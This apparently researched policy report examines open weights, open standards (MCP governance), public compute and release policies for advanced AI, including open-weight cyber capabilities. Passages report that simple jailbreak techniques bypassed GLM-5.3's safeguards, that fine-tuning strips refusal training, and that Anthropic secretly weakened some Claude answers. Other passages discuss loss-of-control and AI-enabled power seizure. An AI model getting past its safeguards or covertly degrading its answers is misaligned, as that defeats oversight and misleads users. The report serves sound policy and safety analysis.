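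Others have made similar claims. Jeremy Nixon, a former Google Brain researcher who founded the start-up Infinity, told Business Insider that his company's agents had rebuilt something like CUDA for the chip maker D-Matrix in ten hours. Xu Bing, who runs the AI software start-up INT21, replied that people still have to check and optimise such code. Nvidia also uses coding agents to improve CUDA, so its competitors have to catch up with software that keeps getting better.

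快科技's *NVIDIA最深的护城河要凉！AMD放言：CUDA已不值一提* (2026) reports a stronger claim from Andrew Dieckman, an AMD vice-president, who says he hardly discusses CUDA with customers any more because they use serving programs that hide it. The article warns that AMD has an obvious interest in saying so. Dieckman is probably right about companies that run finished models, but most of those companies never wrote their own GPU kernels.

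If agents can cut the cost of porting from $600,000 to $60,000, the team with 100 chips would move for a discount of 3.4% instead of 34%, without anyone agreeing on a standard. But the team might then depend on the company behind the agent. Since June, Anthropic has diverted some requests about frontier model development to a weaker model, and it could extend that limit to kernels. A good open-weight coding model would avoid that dependence.

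### How often developers switch

There are few published figures on switching. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical decision-makers in 2025 and found that 11% had changed their model supplier in the previous year. Another 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23% had done neither. There seems to be no comparable survey for chips, only stories about particular companies.

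A low rate of switching could mean that customers are locked in or that they are happy. Telling which requires seeing what they do when a competitor cuts its price. Companies such as Vercel and Databricks, which route requests to many models, have the necessary records. They could publish the share of spending that moves within three months of a 20% price cut, and compare customers who use a common format with those who have written code for one supplier. If both groups moved equally often, the format would be making little difference to switching.

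Somebody could ask several small teams to move the same training program to another make of chip, and record how many hours and how much agent time each team needed to reach 90% of the program's original efficiency. Repeating the test every year would show whether CUDA's hold is weakening for people outside the largest companies. It would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, far less than governments are about to spend on machines.

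### The Model Context Protocol

The best-known open standard in AI so far is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic built it for its own teams and released it in November 2024. Before then, connecting ten applications to 100 tools could take up to 1,000 separate connectors. With MCP, each application needs one "client" and each tool one "server", or 110 pieces of software in all. The client gets a list of what the server offers, the model chooses a tool and supplies the inputs, and the server carries out the request and returns the result.

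Anthropic's competitors adopted the protocol quickly. By December 9, 2025, when Anthropic gave it to the new Agentic AI Foundation, developers had published more than 10,000 servers, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that also looks after Linux and PyTorch. The new foundation's other first projects were goose, an agent program from the payments company Block, and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's convention for giving coding agents instructions (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents from different makers work together, joined them in August 2026 (A2A Protocol, *A New Chapter for A2A*, 2026).

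MCP mostly spreads the use of AI, for example by connecting a chatbot to a calendar, rather than the ability to train models. But it also helps new model developers, who can put a model behind an MCP client and offer customers thousands of existing tools on the first day, without persuading each tool's maker to support it.

### Who pays, who votes and who decides

The foundation and the protocol have separate governance. Companies pay to join the foundation, and what they pay determines their say in how it is run. The Agentic AI Foundation lists four kinds of membership:

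| Membership | Dues for existing Linux Foundation members | Representation |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A guaranteed board seat each, for eight members only |
| Gold | $200,000 | May nominate candidates for a shared, elected board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of staff | Working groups, but no guaranteed board seat |
| Associate | Free, for approved non-profits, universities and public bodies | No vote |

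The eight Platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and no places are left. Each also has a representative on the Technical Committee, which reviews proposals for new projects. The committee records its meetings and lets anyone watch, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026). Nalley chairs the board and works for Amazon.

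Total membership grew from 49 organisations at the launch to 146 by February. By October it had reached 305 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), while the number of guaranteed seats stayed at eight. Anthropic spent more than $350,000 on compute every five minutes in the third quarter of 2026, but most start-ups cannot afford that sum. The day after the launch, Melvin Carvalho said on a web-standards mailing list that it looked like "a pay for access model" (reply to Cornejo, 2025, *Agentic AI Foundation*).

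That description fits the board, but the board doesn't write the protocol. Under the Model Context Protocol project's rules, anyone can propose a change, and the Core Maintainers discuss it and vote. Two of them, the Lead Maintainers, can veto any decision and appoint or remove the others. All hold their positions as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat. The project chose this arrangement partly to "prevent capture by any single organization", according to its rationale.

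In practice, Anthropic employees make up half of the eight Core Maintainers and hold both vetoes. David Soria Parra, one of the two Lead Maintainers, works at Anthropic, and Builder Daily (2026) reports that the other, Den Delimarsky, does too. Two of the six other Core Maintainers, Paul Carleton and Peter Alexander, also work there. The remaining four include Clare Liguori of Amazon and Nick Cooper of OpenAI.

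The Lead Maintainers' power has limits. Changing the governance rules takes two-thirds of the Core Maintainers, so at least two people from outside Anthropic would have to agree, and the Linux Foundation's project company must also approve the change. But only a Lead Maintainer can propose a change, so the other members cannot start the process of removing the veto. If Anthropic blocked something that everyone else wanted, the licence would let the others copy the specification and continue it under another name. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI could certainly afford to do this. The threat of a split probably restrains Anthropic more than the voting rules do.

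The people who control a standard can also impose work on everyone who uses it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes how the version of July 28, 2026, broke with earlier ones by dropping the opening exchange that set up each session, among other changes. The change had a good reason, because the new design is easier to run across many machines. But a large company can assign a few engineers to the update, while the owner of a small tool may have to spend a week on it.

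Giving MCP away has therefore spread the right to use and copy it very widely, but it has spread control over MCP's future much less. The right to use and copy it may be enough for most developers, who want assurance that Anthropic can't start charging for it or shut them out.

### Capture or merit

Some critics worry less about the committee that sets a standard than about the products that use it. *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again* (2025), from the Social Science Research Council, takes Android as its main example. Anyone can use Android's open-source code, but Google kept control because it owned the apps and services that made an Android phone worth buying. Phone makers who wanted Google's app store, Maps or YouTube had to preinstall the whole set of Google apps and make some Google services the default. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion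 over these practices. Many other companies' apps also relied on Google's software to work, and when Amazon tried selling a phone without it, the phone largely failed.

Something similar could happen with AI agents. Developers used to run the agent program on their own machines and call a model only when they needed an answer, so they could change models fairly easily. OpenAI's Responses API, released in March 2025, moved much of that work to OpenAI's servers, along with tools such as web search and file search. Google later launched a comparable service. A developer who leaves such a service has to replace the agent and its tools as well as the model. According to the article, developers are also likely to favour the provider's own tools, because requests to an outside MCP server take longer.

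The speed argument seems weak. If an outside tool adds a tenth of a second per request, an agent that makes 50 requests loses five seconds on a job that may take many minutes. Stored work is a better reason to worry. A company whose agents keep months of files and history with one provider will find it hard to move, however open the protocol is. Open Responses doesn't solve this. It makes the format of OpenAI's interface available to everyone, but it also lets providers add their own features, including hosted search, and customers who rely on those features are locked in again.

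Jim Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, doesn't think a leading product is necessarily a problem. He cites Kubernetes, a program for managing software across many machines, as evidence that "dominance emerges from merit and not vendor control". Google released Kubernetes in 2014 and gave it to a new foundation the following year. It had serious competitors, including one from Docker, but by the end of 2017 Docker, Amazon and Microsoft were all supporting it. Google's cloud business is still smaller than Amazon's and Microsoft's, so inventing the standard did not give Google control of the cloud market.

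Kubernetes is a strong example, even though Zemlin's foundation hosts it. Besides the open code, customers needed computers to run it on, which several large companies were eager to rent out. Each company had to pass the same tests before calling its service Kubernetes. With Android, phone makers also needed Google's apps, which only Google could supply. Whether MCP turns out more like Kubernetes or Android depends on whether people can get equally good agents, tools and storage from several suppliers.

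The record so far is encouraging. In 2025 OpenAI extended MCP with poorly documented features that let other companies' apps appear inside ChatGPT, which might have split the standard. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic worked with an independent project on a common version, MCP Apps, which came out in January 2026 and works in ChatGPT, Claude and other products. The companies had published their joint proposal in November 2025, before the foundation existed, though Nalley credits the foundation's neutral governance for the cooperation. They seem to have cooperated because both wanted more apps, and they may not cooperate when their interests differ.

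To settle this dispute, it would help to know what share of MCP traffic passes through the three largest clients, how much of it goes to tools that the client's owner also runs, and how often the maintainers accept a proposal that Anthropic's employees opposed. Member and download counts won't settle it, because both would also rise under a captured standard. Somebody could already count the accepted proposals by going through the maintainers' votes. Only the companies that run the clients can provide the traffic figures, and so far they have little reason to.

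## The case for limiting who can build advanced AI

Advocates of all four approaches assume that the world is better off when more people can build advanced AI. Critics mostly accept this for small and specialised models. They object to spreading the most capable systems, because a few people could use one to shut down hospital networks or design a disease, and because somebody might build one that nobody can control.

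*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares AI with nuclear weapons. Rival governments have cooperated to keep uranium and plutonium away from terrorists, and the paper proposes that they do the same with the main ingredients of AI. Compute security would cover chips, information security would cover research secrets and model weights, and AI security would cover the safeguards on finished systems. The comparison works well for chips, which are physical objects made in a handful of factories, but badly for weights, which a thief can copy without removing the original and then reproduce at almost no cost.

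### Keeping the option to stop

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they one day decide it has become too dangerous. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. In the plan he considers, governments ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips as they leave the factory. They also restrict research that would let people train dangerous models with less compute.

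The plan depends on having few builders to watch. Barnett points out that most AI compute is in relatively few large data centres, a few factories make virtually all the best chips, and fairly few researchers can advance the frontier. He rates how hard it would be to reverse each development that could make the plan unworkable. Several of these developments correspond to the four approaches.

| Approach | What it could spread | How hard Barnett thinks this is to reverse |
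|---|---|---|
| Open weights | A catastrophically dangerous model, if somebody releases one | Almost impossible |
| Open science | Methods that need less compute | Almost impossible |
| Public compute | Chips that governments cannot track | Difficult |
| Open standards | Training software that runs on more kinds of chip | Not rated |

Public compute fits this plan better than it appears to in the table. The location of a supercomputer with 40,000 chips is well known, and a public body already decides who may use part of it. Barnett is worried about chips in hidden or uncooperative places.

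Better methods would gradually weaken any limit on training compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. GPT-6 Astra took roughly 900 times as much compute as the main Olmo 3 run. If the slowest of these rates continued, a developer could match GPT-6 Astra with Olmo 3's compute after about six years, or after 20 months at the fastest rate. Even six years is not long for governments to negotiate a treaty, build a monitoring system and persuade their rivals to join.

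Barnett argues that governments should act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because training is much easier to police than use. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but running it takes only a few. Kimi K3, for example, runs on three ordinary servers, and its weights fit on a single large hard drive. To stop people using a released model of that size, governments would have to monitor even very small clusters. Keeping the weights secret would not fully solve the problem, because no country could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

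Barnett defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, to include models that could do great harm directly, models that could substantially help to build such a model, and anything that somebody could modify into either. A very good programming model might qualify because it speeds up AI research, even if nearly everyone used it to build websites. People who think AI research will stay hard to automate, or that faster research is not very dangerous, will want to restrict far fewer models than he does.

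### How safeguards fail after release

A developer that runs its own service can monitor for abuse, improve its safeguards, ban users and withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, explains that a developer who releases the weights permanently loses all these options. The only safeguards left are those trained into the weights, mostly a tendency to refuse harmful requests.

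Further training can remove that habit. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small amount of fine-tuning is often enough, and that methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge tend to hide it instead. The admission is striking because the framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models. Once one skilled team has altered a model, it can publish the result for people who could not have made the changes themselves.

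Safeguards can also fail by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which harmless, widely used training data weakened a model's safety training. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer records may therefore weaken the model's safeguards without noticing.

Developers have had more success by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Tse and colleagues report that models trained this way resist later tampering much better and do just as well on unrelated tasks. But these models can still use dangerous information supplied in a document. The method also seems better suited to specialised biology than to hacking, which takes many of the same skills as ordinary programming.

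### What open-weight models can do now

Most of the recent public evidence is about hacking. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model when it was released in June 2026, but was well behind the best closed American models. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and found that safeguards barely interfered. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results overstate what these models could do against a well-protected company.

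GLM-5.3 followed in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could build complete cyberattacks on its own, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had done about five months earlier. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never got past Claude's. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and they chose the techniques, so the comparison with Claude deserves some caution.

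Epoch AI has no model to sell, and its findings support the same conclusion. Its *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate that the best open-weight model trails closed ones by six to seven months in cyber ability. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes what that level of ability means in practice. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in its Firefox browser, the fix is often public before users receive the update. Given up to 48 hours and only the information available at the time of each release, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26.

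Each attack cost about $1,000 in compute. Ament and colleagues had spent much more on preparation, and their total for Firefox exceeded $100,000. They spent a similar sum on Google Chrome without a successful attack, but they don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe. The attacks on the latest versions of Firefox relied on an unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in October.

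None of the companies that hosted the model for these experiments, including Z.ai itself, blocked anything. A company that hosts a model can refuse a request, but only if it notices the request and wants to refuse it. Ament and colleagues had described their work as a security exercise, and a real attacker would say the same.

### Bostrom on the short run and the long run

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated the near-term effects of openness from the long-term effects, and judged the long-term effects much less favourably.

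Bostrom thought nearly any increase in openness was desirable in the short run. Code and algorithms cost almost nothing to share, so publishing them lets more people use existing techniques sooner. He was less sure about the following years, because companies may spend less on research if they can't profit from their ideas. He guessed that a single laboratory would speed up progress by choosing to be more open, but that a rule forcing everyone to be open could speed it up or slow it down.

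He considered two long-run problems. The control problem is how to design very advanced AI so that it does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who have such AI to use it for the common good. Openness affects both mainly by making the race between developers closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mostly in compute and data, so more of them stay near the front.

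Suppose a developer has an extremely capable system and needs another six months to design and test a way of controlling it. If the developer is a year ahead of its competitors, it can do that work and still be first, but if it is only two months ahead, it must either skip the work or let a less careful competitor overtake it. A short lead also puts pressure on developers to skip safety measures that make a system slower or less useful.

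A large group of competitors is also more likely to include a reckless one. If each of n developers has a 5% chance of going ahead without adequate safeguards, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This probability is 23% with five developers and 64% with twenty. Real developers do not decide independently, since they watch one another and a single law can bind several of them. But twenty developers in eight countries are harder to bring under one law than five in California.

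The best open-weight models are now several months behind the best closed ones, which is close to the delay in Bostrom's example. If a closed developer paused for six months, anyone might then be able to download a model about as good as its own. But open models probably affect the race less than this comparison suggests. Their developers learn partly from the leaders, and might slow down if the leaders did. Each leading closed company also has other closed companies close behind it, so it would find a pause difficult even if nobody released weights.

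Openness does better on part of the political problem, because it makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk giving this as a reason for founding OpenAI in 2015. But if some future technology makes attack much easier than defence, the danger grows with every additional group that has it. Bostrom also thought a world with many independent powers would find it harder to agree on joint protection. He tentatively concluded that the political effects of openness were negative on balance for reducing the risk of human extinction.

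Bostrom expected open algorithms to shift power towards those with the most compute, which he described as fairly widely distributed. But five companies now own about 71% of the world's AI compute, so publishing methods adds fewer competitors to the race than he feared and spreads power less than advocates of openness hope.

Bostrom thought sharing safety techniques was clearly good, as long as it did not reveal too much else, and he welcomed openness about a developer's goals and governance. He thought sharing code and scientific results does most of its harm near the end of the race to build advanced AI. A developer could therefore share them early on and stop later, but then nobody could rely on its promise to share the final system.

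### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the extra harm it causes, compared with a world in which everything else is still available. A release that helps attackers do something they could already do adds little risk. Supporters of open weights often cite marginal risk because most open-weight releases offer abilities that a closed model already has.

The marginal risk of releasing a model has to be measured against what an attacker could otherwise get. A closed model with strong safeguards counts only to the extent that the attacker can trick it, steal its weights or distil it. Judging one release at a time can also mislead. If ten successive models are each 10% more dangerous than the last, each increase looks small, but the tenth model is about 2.6 times as dangerous as the one before the series began.

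Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns the idea into a simple model. Without a release, each group has to wait for a substitute, such as a stolen copy or another company's model. If a group finds substitutes at an average rate of λ a year, the chance that it still has none after t years is

e^(−λt)

An immediate release would have given the group the ability at once, so this is also the share of the ability's full value that the group owes to the release at time t. Commey's starting values are 0.95 for well-resourced attackers and 0.70 for defenders. Opportunistic attackers lack money and skill and rarely find a substitute, so their rate is close to zero.

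| Group | Average wait without a release | Gain after 6 months | Gain after 1 year | Gain after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced attackers | 1.05 years | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 70% | 50% | 25% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Very long | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% |

On these values, withholding a model delays defenders more than the spies and organised criminals it is meant to stop, which supports release. But the last row supports restriction, because release gives opportunists an ability they would not otherwise have.

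The result depends on how much harm opportunists do. If a unit of ability counts the same whoever has it, then after a year the release has given attackers 139 units and defenders 50. If opportunists do only a tenth as much harm per unit as the professionals, the weighted totals are 49 for attackers and 50 for defenders. With the totals this close, the permanent loss of control over the weights would make release the worse choice, although the model's many peaceful uses might outweigh that loss.

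Commey chose these values for illustration and did not measure them. When he varied thirteen inputs together, each of the four release policies he compared was best for some combinations, and the share of combinations each policy won changed a good deal with the limits he set. The model can't settle the argument, but it shows which measurements would help, such as how long hospitals and small software projects actually wait for a useful substitute and how many new attackers appear after a release.

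### Defenders, concentrated power and hidden mistakes

Clem Delangue runs Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July intrusion into its systems. He argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI risk non-profit, calls this overstated. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he says a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

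Papadatos seems right about hospitals, and Delangue seems right about companies with good security teams. The Firefox experiment supports Papadatos, since the attacks worked by exploiting the delay before users got their updates. Ament and colleagues recommend shipping fixes faster, and both Firefox and Chrome now update weekly. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more.

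Defenders can also get strong models without a public release. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. That is a large benefit, but Anthropic decided who got access, and it might never have chosen a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program.

The second reply is that concentrated control of AI is itself dangerous. Someone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Tom Davidson and other researchers have argued that AI could take over much of this work. A handful of people with exclusive control of the best systems, whether in a government or an AI company, might then no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

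Nobody has yet seized a country this way, so the argument is mostly theoretical, as is much of the argument about uncontrollable AI. The argument most directly supports having several independent developers, and outsiders who can check what the best systems do and whom they obey. Neither requires weights that anyone can download. But a plan like Barnett's would give governments great power over who may build AI, and its supporters need to explain what would stop a bad government from abusing that power.

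Konwinski makes a related complaint about companies. He thinks many leaders of frontier laboratories are thoughtful, but says that "good intentions are not a governance system". In his view, Anthropic's real error in secretly weakening some of Claude's answers was assuming that the decision was its to make.

Secrecy can also hide mistakes. Bostrom suggested that developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about ability, because a weak model soon fails at its tasks while an unsafe one may appear fine for years. If so, outside scrutiny should help safety research more than it helps a developer build stronger systems. Some safety research requires access to the weights, including part of the work of AISI's Model Transparency team. A developer could give trusted researchers the weights without publishing them, although it might not choose its harshest critics.

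### Staged, delayed and vetted release

Most proposals fall between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, would make openness depend on evidence that a model is safe enough. They found no common standard for deciding this, so one company could publish a model that another would have considered too dangerous to release. The more careful company would then lose business without making anyone much safer.

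Staged release widens access in steps, with time to look for problems at each one. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example. Z.ai first let vetted security partners test the model, then opened access more widely, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Fasano and colleagues say Z.ai released the same model without meaningful safeguards. Both accounts can be true, because a staged release gives defenders time to prepare but does not make the safeguards in the final weights harder to remove.

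A delayed release gives selected defenders a head start before everyone else gets the weights. It works only if they finish protecting their systems before the release date, and before attackers find a substitute. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ a year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ, and the delay lasts τ years, Commey's assumptions give the chance of success as

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

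Suppose defenders need six months on average, so μ is 2, and attackers find substitutes at Commey's rate of 0.95. A three-month delay then succeeds 35% of the time, a six-month delay 52%, and a one-year delay 64%. No delay succeeds more than 68% of the time, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first. If defenders needed only one month on average, the three-month delay would succeed 89% of the time. Helping defenders install fixes quickly can therefore do more good than delaying the model's release longer.

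With vetted access, approved researchers use a model under agreed conditions and nobody else gets it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks whether access through a developer's service, with light monitoring for misuse, could provide the benefits of wide access without the danger. Such a service could probably provide most of those benefits to people who only use a model, but it would do much less for people who want to build, since they need to change the weights and keep the result.

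*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists two technical possibilities: models that run only on particular hardware, and models that nobody can fine-tune for dangerous purposes. If these worked reliably, releasing model weights would be much safer. The second would need to block dangerous changes while allowing useful ones, and developers have not yet found a dependable way to do this.

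Tse and colleagues published a framework in November 2026 that combines several of these ideas. Under it, developers would test what a skilled, well-funded team could make a model do after removing its safeguards, then place the model in one of three zones.

- Green: the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for altered versions, and the developer can publish the weights.
- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with precautions, such as staged release, vetted access or keeping the model on a hosted service.
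- Red: the model has crossed a line set in advance, and the developer suspends the release.

The limits are stricter for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer can't add protection later. They also depend on how well society can cope, so a model might move from yellow to green once hospitals have better defences. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, nobody can take it back, and governments and companies can only try to limit the damage.

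The framework largely lets developers choose the zone, which is a serious weakness when a company stands to gain from releasing quickly. It also omits the risk of losing control of an AI system, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk. Barnett would strongly disagree, since one of his main fears is that a released model could be used to build more dangerous successors.

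### Who can refuse or stop a user

The approaches differ a great deal in how much control they leave with developers and governments.

| Approach | Can anyone refuse a user? | Can anyone stop a user later? | What does the user keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model through its owner's service | Yes | Yes, quickly | Answers already received, including any used for distillation |
| Vetted access on the developer's machines | Yes, case by case | Yes, quickly | Research findings |
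| Weights sent to approved users | Yes, case by case | Mostly through contracts and courts | A full copy of the model |
| Open weights | No | No | A full copy of the model |
| Open science | No | No | The methods, and any published data |
| Public compute | Yes, whoever allots the time | Yes, by ending the award | Usually any model already trained |
| Open standards | No | No | The specification |

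Of the four remedies, only public compute lets more people build advanced AI while still allowing reviewers to reject dangerous projects. That safeguard works only if reviewers understand what an applicant plans to do and the applicant can't get chips elsewhere.

Governments also keep some indirect control over open weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer loses control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious candidate for the largest models. Few people own the 24 H100s needed to run Kimi K3, so most users depend on a cloud company that could cut them off. There is no such chokepoint for a model that runs on a laptop.

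### US policy in 2026

The US government has so far been stricter with closed American models than with open ones. In June its export-control order led Anthropic to take two closed models offline. An executive order of June 2 also set up a way for the government to examine certain models before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the government can access a model up to 30 days before its release.

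On August 4, White House officials showed companies the voluntary framework for these tests, which focuses on cybersecurity risks. Three people familiar with the policy said it would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that the exemption is for American companies' open-weight models and that the White House has no plans to publish the framework. The public therefore has to rely on anonymous accounts of its contents.

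Xinhua's sources said the framework covers only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber abilities, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would very probably have to submit theirs. Companies and officials may disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means. Open-weight models could also face review later if there is a breakthrough in their abilities.

The exemption for open-weight models makes some sense on grounds of marginal risk, because American open-weight models were less capable than the best closed ones. But testing before release is most valuable for a model that nobody can recall afterwards. A rule based on capability alone would exempt weak models, whether open or closed, and would require a dangerous open model to be tested before its developer published it.

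The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also encouraged developers to release open models. But open-weight AI was missing from the White House's list of 15 technologies critical to national security, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, August 20, 2026).

Officials worry more about Chinese open models. In November, Reuters reported that the Treasury Department and the White House science office had discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. The discussions might not lead to a formal rule, according to the story as carried by AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The government had not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in July that it could sanction any that stole intellectual property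 through distillation.

Two House committee chairmen have started their own investigation. They wrote to DoorDash, to Airbnb, whose customer-service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen, and to the maker of Cursor, which built Composer 2 on a version of Kimi. Airbnb replied that it uses only a few Chinese models, all through approved American providers.

A disclosure rule would do almost nothing about misuse, because criminals would ignore it. It would mainly affect companies like Cursor that build their products on Chinese weights. Some of them might be embarrassed into switching to American open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and others might go back to renting a closed model.

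## How much a downloaded model lets its holder build

Nvidia and its co-signatories argue that open weights turn customers into developers, and companies like Cursor are the best evidence for this. James Landay's phrase "open distribution" suggests a smaller effect. Both views may be right, because they concern different levels of ability. A downloaded model makes its holder a user, but it is harder to establish how many holders go on to adapt it, make something substantially new from it, or train a model of their own.

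### Using a model

Open-weight models handle a large share of the work when programmers can switch models easily. OpenRouter passes requests to models from many companies. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models there by token count were open-weight, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and seven of those eight came from Chinese developers. On August 3, DeepSeek overtook Google, which had received the most requests for 51 weeks.

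OpenRouter's customers are not typical, though. Someone who only wants Claude will usually buy it from Anthropic. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) decided against using OpenRouter's figures in *Economies of Open Intelligence* because they cover a limited selection of users and models, skewed towards models that developers can't easily get elsewhere.

Another sign of growth is that Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for its customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that this is twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. The dates are five months apart, and OpenAI's figure leaves out ChatGPT, so Fireworks has not overtaken OpenAI as a whole.

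Closed models still earn most of the money. Longpre and colleagues cite a November 2025 paper by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, which put closed models at 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. The usage figure is probably out of date after the summer of 2026, but the revenue figure may have changed less. At a dollar per million tokens, which is probably generous, Fireworks would earn $14.6 billion a year from 40 trillion tokens a day, less than a quarter of the $65 billion that Cloutier and colleagues give for Anthropic alone.

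None of these figures shows who is building. A company that sends its requests to Fireworks instead of OpenAI has changed supplier and may have saved money, but it is still at level one. Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed developers in 2026 and found that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to be used in a finished product. As obstacles, 27% of developers named the cost of computing and infrastructure and 18% named the difficulty of fine-tuning. Another 17% thought the models weren't good enough, so better weights alone would not remove the main obstacle for most of these developers.

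### Adapting a model

The most detailed evidence on adaptation comes from Hugging Face's logs. Longpre and colleagues, some of whom work there, analysed logs from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models.

Raw download counts are misleading because software fetches many of the files automatically. For example, the serving program vLLM downloads OPT-125M, a small, old model that hardly anyone uses, during routine testing. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted only one download per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 total downloads. In many comparisons, they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old.

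The first two filters removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on the site but only 2.4% of the downloads. So about a million uploaded models have almost no users. Some are probably tests or abandoned experiments, and a count of uploaded models would greatly exaggerate how many people have built something useful.

Hugging Face doesn't reliably record what data a model was trained on or which earlier model it came from. To find out, Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to research the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. This gave a sample of 2,875 different models, which accounted for 49.6% of all downloads.

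The makers of popular models have changed a great deal. The table gives each group's share of downloads.

| Maker of the model | 2022 and earlier | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Individuals with no stated affiliation | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |
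| Online communities | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |

Large American companies lost the largest share of downloads. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022 and a marginal share by 2025. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, Chinese organisations had 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team accounted for most of the Chinese share.

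These national figures cover only some of the newer downloads. Individuals made 33.8% of them, and Longpre and colleagues didn't assign individuals to a country, to protect their privacy. Another 23.8% went to groups classed as international or online. Chinese organisations had overtaken American ones, but the data can't show whether the same was true of individuals.

The change that best supports advocates of open weights followed the 2022 release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Thousands of people made small LoRA files that taught it a particular artistic style or character. Image generators of this kind went from under 1% of downloads to 20% in about a year, and the share of developers outside the top 20 rose from 20% to more than half. Other things were changing at the same time, but hobbyists could hardly have made these files without the weights, so open weights clearly do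 create builders at level two.

#### Measuring concentration

Longpre and colleagues measure concentration mainly with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all developers' market shares. It is 1 if a single developer has every download and close to zero if thousands have equal shares. Squaring makes the largest shares count for most of the total.

The result depends heavily on who gets the credit for an adapted model. Suppose Alibaba's own copy of a Qwen model gets 40 of every 100 downloads, and sixty hobbyists have each fine-tuned it and get one download apiece. If each download counts for whoever uploaded the file, the index is

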